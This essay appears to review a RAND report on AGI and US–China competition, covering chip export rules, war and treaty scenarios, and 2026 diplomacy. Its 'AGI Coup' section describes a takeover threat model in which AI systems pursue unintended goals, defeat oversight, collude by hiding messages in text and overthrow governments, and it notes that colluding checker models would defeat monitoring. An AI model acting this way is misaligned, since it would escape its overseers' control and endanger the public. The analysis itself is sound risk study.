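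The newest rule, on remote access, closes the gap the 2022 controls left for chips rented abroad. BIS (2026) announced it on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies to foreign subsidiaries of those companies. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

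"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the scale that the 2022 rules used for single chips. That is about 2,400 A100s, or about 760 H200s, which score roughly 15,800 points each. The largest American data centers have hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because linked data centers count together toward it.

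The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. It formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights.

Washington may be willing to sell China older chips but want to keep it away from the newest ones, which Chinese companies had been renting in Southeast Asia. That would reconcile selling H200s to China with restricting rentals in Malaysia. But the administration may not have had a single plan. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

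Pavel and colleagues were mainly concerned with countries that help make chips, but Washington now also needs countries that host data centers to help enforce the rule. It could impose the rule without their consent because American law covers the chips wherever they are, but local authorities are better placed to find out who is really using a server in Johor. They may not be eager to help if the rule costs them investment. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that it could end the region's data center boom. More restrictions may follow. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, reported that members of Congress wanted to add several to the annual defense bill.

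### Conclusions without recommendations

The report ends with six factors that shaped the results across its scenarios. It describes centralization as perhaps the most important. The others are competition between the United States and China, relations between governments and companies, countries' ability to govern AI together, the difficulty of alignment, and how well societies cope with economic and social disruption.

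They draw three implications for policymakers. Investing in American leadership in research, development and talent is "a foundational strategy" in several of the favorable scenarios. Strong alliances built on shared principles for governing AGI appear crucial to protecting American interests. Safety and alignment work may be necessary whatever happens between countries.

Earlier, however, the authors write that they "do not offer specific policy recommendations". The two statements are compatible if the emphasis is on "specific". They name no agency, budget or law, and they list export controls only as a possible means of affecting centralization, so citing the report in favor of stricter chip controls goes beyond what it says. But the three implications are still advice, and are based on the view that a good outcome is one in which the United States gains power.

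The advice is also easy to accept because it avoids difficult choices. A government that wants to stay ahead may be tempted to spend less time on safety testing. An alliance that excludes China may make it harder to build the trust between major powers that the authors consider necessary for governing AGI. They do not say which aim should take priority, perhaps partly because their interviewees disagreed about how to widen the American lead.

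### The CNAS study of 2026

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also assumes that AGI is near or already exists. Pavel and his co-authors start with who gains, while Stokes asks more directly how AGI would produce power. A country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. The study considers effects on economic growth, control of information, military strength and domestic politics, as well as the danger of losing control of AI. This fills a gap in the RAND report, which mostly assumes that a lead in AGI brings power, although Pavel and his co-authors call that assumption uncertain.

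Stokes also follows the contest from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it. He examines whether China is pursuing AGI at all, and finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. If he is right, scenarios in which both governments race for AGI may exaggerate how similar their aims are.

One of the CNAS study's nine explicit recommendations is that the United States ensure its resources and technology do not aid China's AI development, which is hard to reconcile with licensing 879,000 chips. Another is that it set up diplomatic channels on AI with both its allies and China, which would be more official than the talks suggested in Cold War 2. President Trump and President Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer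 or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. The United States would then be the fast follower, with no guarantee that coming second would be good enough.

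## The 2025 report on loss of control, war and a halt to AI development

In the report's other four scenarios, neither the United States nor China gets what it wanted from AGI. The technology spreads to everyone, escapes its developers' control, provokes a conflict, or frightens governments into signing a treaty that they then cheat on. These four dangers are hard to reduce together because limiting AGI to a few actors may make an AI takeover or an attack by a frightened rival more likely.

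### The Wild Frontier

In this scenario, governments cannot stop the spread of AGI. Export controls fail, new producers learn to make advanced chips, and powerful models become widely available because developers publish them, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheap to build. Companies rush to automate work, criminals launch better cyberattacks, and the least careful developers train ASI. People use the systems for tasks too complicated for anyone to check, so some systems fail in dangerous ways. Governments have to deal with all of this at once and run short of resources.

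The scenario's main assumption is that AGI is cheap and easy to develop. Part of the scenario is already familiar, since strong open-weight models trail the leading ones by months. But a capable model does not make a small group as powerful as a state, which can run far more copies. Attacks would also have to be much cheaper than defenses for governments to lose as much power as they do in the scenario.

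AGI also spreads widely in the report's coalition scenario, but there it makes society safer by giving people cheaper ways to fight off cyberattacks. The two scenarios differ largely in whether defenders keep up with attackers. Virtually all the experts interviewed worried that society would not be resilient enough, even if AGI did what its developers intended.

Pavel and his co-authors compare the scenario with American fears in the 1960s that many countries would follow China in building nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them today, but the same fear may prove more accurate for AI if, as the 2023 paper argued, AI has no chokepoint comparable to bomb material.

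### The AGI Coup

The AGI Coup adds detail that the 2023 paper left out when it suggested that AI could become a geopolitical actor. In it, a few rich companies race to deploy systems that work with superhuman speed and skill. AI takes over AI research, armed forces come to depend on it, and anyone more cautious falls behind. The systems begin to pursue their own goals and become so essential that people who notice the misbehavior cannot switch them off.

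The story needs four assumptions to hold:

1. AI systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them.
3. The systems collude effectively.
4. Together, they can overthrow governments.

For the first, Pavel and colleagues cite theoretical work on why many autonomous agents would seek power, and experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to follow an expert partner that visited colored spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties. The agent had learned to follow its partner rather than find the right order, which is a real failure but far from seeking power.

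The second assumption is partly about people, who tend to defer to automated systems, especially when they have to decide quickly or cannot easily check the answer. Some companies also plan to have AI help design and supervise more advanced AI, and the authors warn that errors could build up from one generation to the next. They add that people devised many safeguards, from seatbelts to nuclear reactor safety measures, only after serious accidents, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

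The evidence for collusion between AI systems is thin. The report cites early research on language models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text, but says its scenario assumes collusion on a much larger scale. It considers whether systems would collude without being trained to cooperate an open area of research. The answer matters to any company that uses some AI systems to check others, because the checkers would be no help if they colluded with the systems they were checking.

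The report describes the fourth assumption as difficult to assess and does not try to explain how a coup would happen. Much depends on what the systems can do, what safeguards surround sensitive operations, and how well governments can monitor and defend key resources. A takeover by military AI systems might resemble an ordinary military coup, but the report describes human examples as a limited guide.

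If each assumption had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. Those odds are only illustrative, and the report gives no odds of its own. It also describes a route with fewer steps, in which people voluntarily hand AGI more and more authority because it is efficient. Misaligned systems could then gain influence without colluding or overthrowing anyone. The report calls this route highly speculative, but it is easier to picture than a coup, since each transfer of authority might look sensible at the time.

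### Mushroom Cloud Computing

This scenario begins with a growing American lead. China's leaders see AI strengthening the US military while chip restrictions keep their own country from AI's economic benefits, and they fear that China will fall behind permanently. They decide on radical action, perhaps a greater effort to control Taiwan, including threats of force. The title suggests nuclear war, but the story ends with the danger of a conflict that "could spiral out of control". The report's grid places the scenario under a halt to AGI development, but the report never explains how the conflict would stop AI. Presumably it would wreck Taiwan's chip factories or cut them off from their customers.

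Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan, which had been buying most of its oil from American companies. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, so its navy was likely to grow weaker the longer it waited. The Japanese government chose to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet, which might have interfered.

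Chips are not much like oil, however, because they keep working for years after an embargo begins. China also makes its own chips, and in 2026 Beijing limited imports of American ones, which a country that feared an embargo would cripple it would be unlikely to do. Japan could hope to use the oil fields it captured, but China would probably get little from TSMC's factories, which need foreign machines, chemicals and software to keep running. China could still deprive American companies of the chips those factories make. A war over Taiwan would therefore make more sense as a way for China to hold the United States back than to catch up.

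The authors acknowledge two differences from 1941: China has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated with the world economy. They think both could restrain Beijing, but perhaps not enough.

Nuclear weapons should make a gamble less tempting, because China could deter an invasion even if it fell far behind in AI. But if Chinese leaders thought AGI could help the United States find their missiles or disable the systems that command them, they might feel more pressure to act early.

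Economic integration may restrain war less than it seems to. Japan depended heavily on American trade, which is why the embargo was so threatening. Trade discourages war mainly while leaders expect the trade to continue, and each new export control gives them a reason to doubt that it will.

The report also cites the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, to show that states take military risks to stop rivals from getting a new technology. Neither target had nuclear weapons, though, and Stuxnet did not start a war. States have also shown restraint, as when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

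The scenario's most important claim is that beliefs about AGI's strategic value, more than its real abilities, could cause a war. Iraq is the best example, because American leaders justified the invasion with weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A lab's progress may be even harder to judge from abroad than a weapons program, so Beijing could wrongly conclude that an American company was weeks away from ASI. In RAND's crisis exercises, belief in a first-mover advantage also made participants more aggressive, although nobody in an exercise risks a real war. But according to the CNAS study, AGI was not yet a central goal in Beijing. As long as that is true, Chinese leaders are less likely to fight over it.

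Such a mistake could happen even if AGI were impossible. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, defines AGI more strictly than the RAND report does, as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area of thought. Lindsay argues that machines cannot take over the judgment about goals and values that guides military decisions, and that companies and defense contractors profit from exaggerating what AI will do. AI has improved a great deal since the essay appeared in November 2025, and an estimate near zero is harder to defend now. Lindsay was not replying to Pavel, but the essay lists miscalculation based on high expectations of AI as a danger, and that is very close to what goes wrong in this scenario.

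*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which the RAND report cites, proposes using the fear of attack to keep the peace, an approach it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state would hold back from trying to dominate others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. But rivals would have to judge how close a secret project was to success, and a wrong guess could cause the attack that everyone wanted to avoid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

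*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, also emphasizes resilience. It deals with the same belief as Pavel's report, that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, though it is not a reply to that report either. The strategy draws on Cold War nuclear planning, in which riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to retaliate, for instance with submarines at sea. A country that can do this has less need to strike first in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They are not trying to win the race or slow it down.

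This could make American leaders less likely to panic. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, though, China is the frightened country. Its leaders would need to believe that China could withstand an American lead, and American chip controls make that harder to believe.

### The Corked Bottle

In this scenario, an AI accident, such as a malfunction that causes large-scale damage to critical infrastructure, leads to a treaty. Governments agree to restrict AGI development and let inspectors monitor their data centers. The United States and China both sign but secretly continue development at a slower pace, so the scenario is an odd fit for the column in which development stops. In the draft shown to the experts, the scenario had the same name, but AGI development halted.

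The scenario depends on a warning that comes early enough to act on. AGI also has to remain expensive or difficult, so that only a few countries and companies need watching. Otherwise the treaty would come too late to prevent the Wild Frontier.

The treaty fails on verification, the ability to check that others comply. Pavel and colleagues compare it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Inspectors could watch crews destroy the missiles and count any that were left. Inspectors at a data center would see racks of chips that might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To tell the difference, they would need information about the work, which companies and governments want to keep secret. They would also have to find every site. The largest data centers are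 hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but a cheater could use a smaller one if developers learned to train models with less compute.

In the scenario, governments also look for indirect signs of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. Those signs would come late, since a country would need powerful AI before its economy could benefit. AI that the treaty allows might also produce some of them.

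The report calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the idea to work at RAND in the 1950s. Each of two captured criminals can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. The table below applies this to the treaty, using illustrative numbers. The American result comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

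| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The United States complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The United States cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China complies, the United States gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If China cheats, the United States gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. Each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by complying.

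Inspections can make complying the better choice. Suppose one country complies and has a probability *p* of catching the other if it cheats, in which case the treaty collapses and both get 2. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* on average, or 4 − 2*p*, while complying is worth 3. With these numbers, complying is better if inspections catch cheating more than half the time.

Fear of AGI can change it too. Suppose both governments think any secret project endangers everyone, and each counts that as a loss of 2 points. Cheating on a partner who complies is now worth 2, less than the 3 for complying. But if the partner cheats, complying is worth −1 and cheating 0. Each government would therefore comply only if it expected the other to do so. The interviewees similarly said that cooperation on AGI was unlikely to succeed if the two powers did not trust each other.

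In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) analyzes more elaborate versions. In the simplest one, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating. Perhaps a country that falls far enough behind in AI can no longer do this. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The accident in the Corked Bottle has a similar effect, because it makes both governments take the danger seriously.

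### Proposals to slow AI, and the talks between Trump and Xi

In 2026 several people proposed slowing AI without waiting for such an accident. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Of the American proposals, theirs is the closest to a joint slowdown with China, though they asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt.

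In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Ninety days is almost as long as the 93-day gap that Raschka measured between the leading American model and the best Chinese open-weight one, but well under half of CAISI's figure of eight months. The actual loss of time would be smaller, since companies could do other work while they waited. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development. Without a matching Chinese commitment, the United States would have to comply while China remained free to continue.

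The payoff table leaves out the United States' lead over China. A joint limit could erase that lead by giving China time to catch up. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The American lead may be one reason they disagreed.

That summit set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' statements. The American statement uses "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general and is unrelated to ASI in the RAND report. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese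 statement still calls the technology AI. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

An incident channel could be useful in several of the report's scenarios. If an AI system malfunctioned and damaged Chinese networks, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that it was not an attack. Beijing would still have to believe them, which is a good reason to start talking early, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

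Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details in November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that they made no commitment to slow development. The arrangement is therefore much weaker than the treaty in the Corked Bottle. It is closer to the openness that the 2025 report recommended for reducing the risk of war in Cold War 2, except that the talks are between governments.

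Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a new agreement on military AI in two different ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version might allow a drone to choose its own target in a small engagement. Even the first could provide little human control if an officer has only a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, because people readily defer to automated systems. Neither government had explained by late November how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

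Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. He also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.
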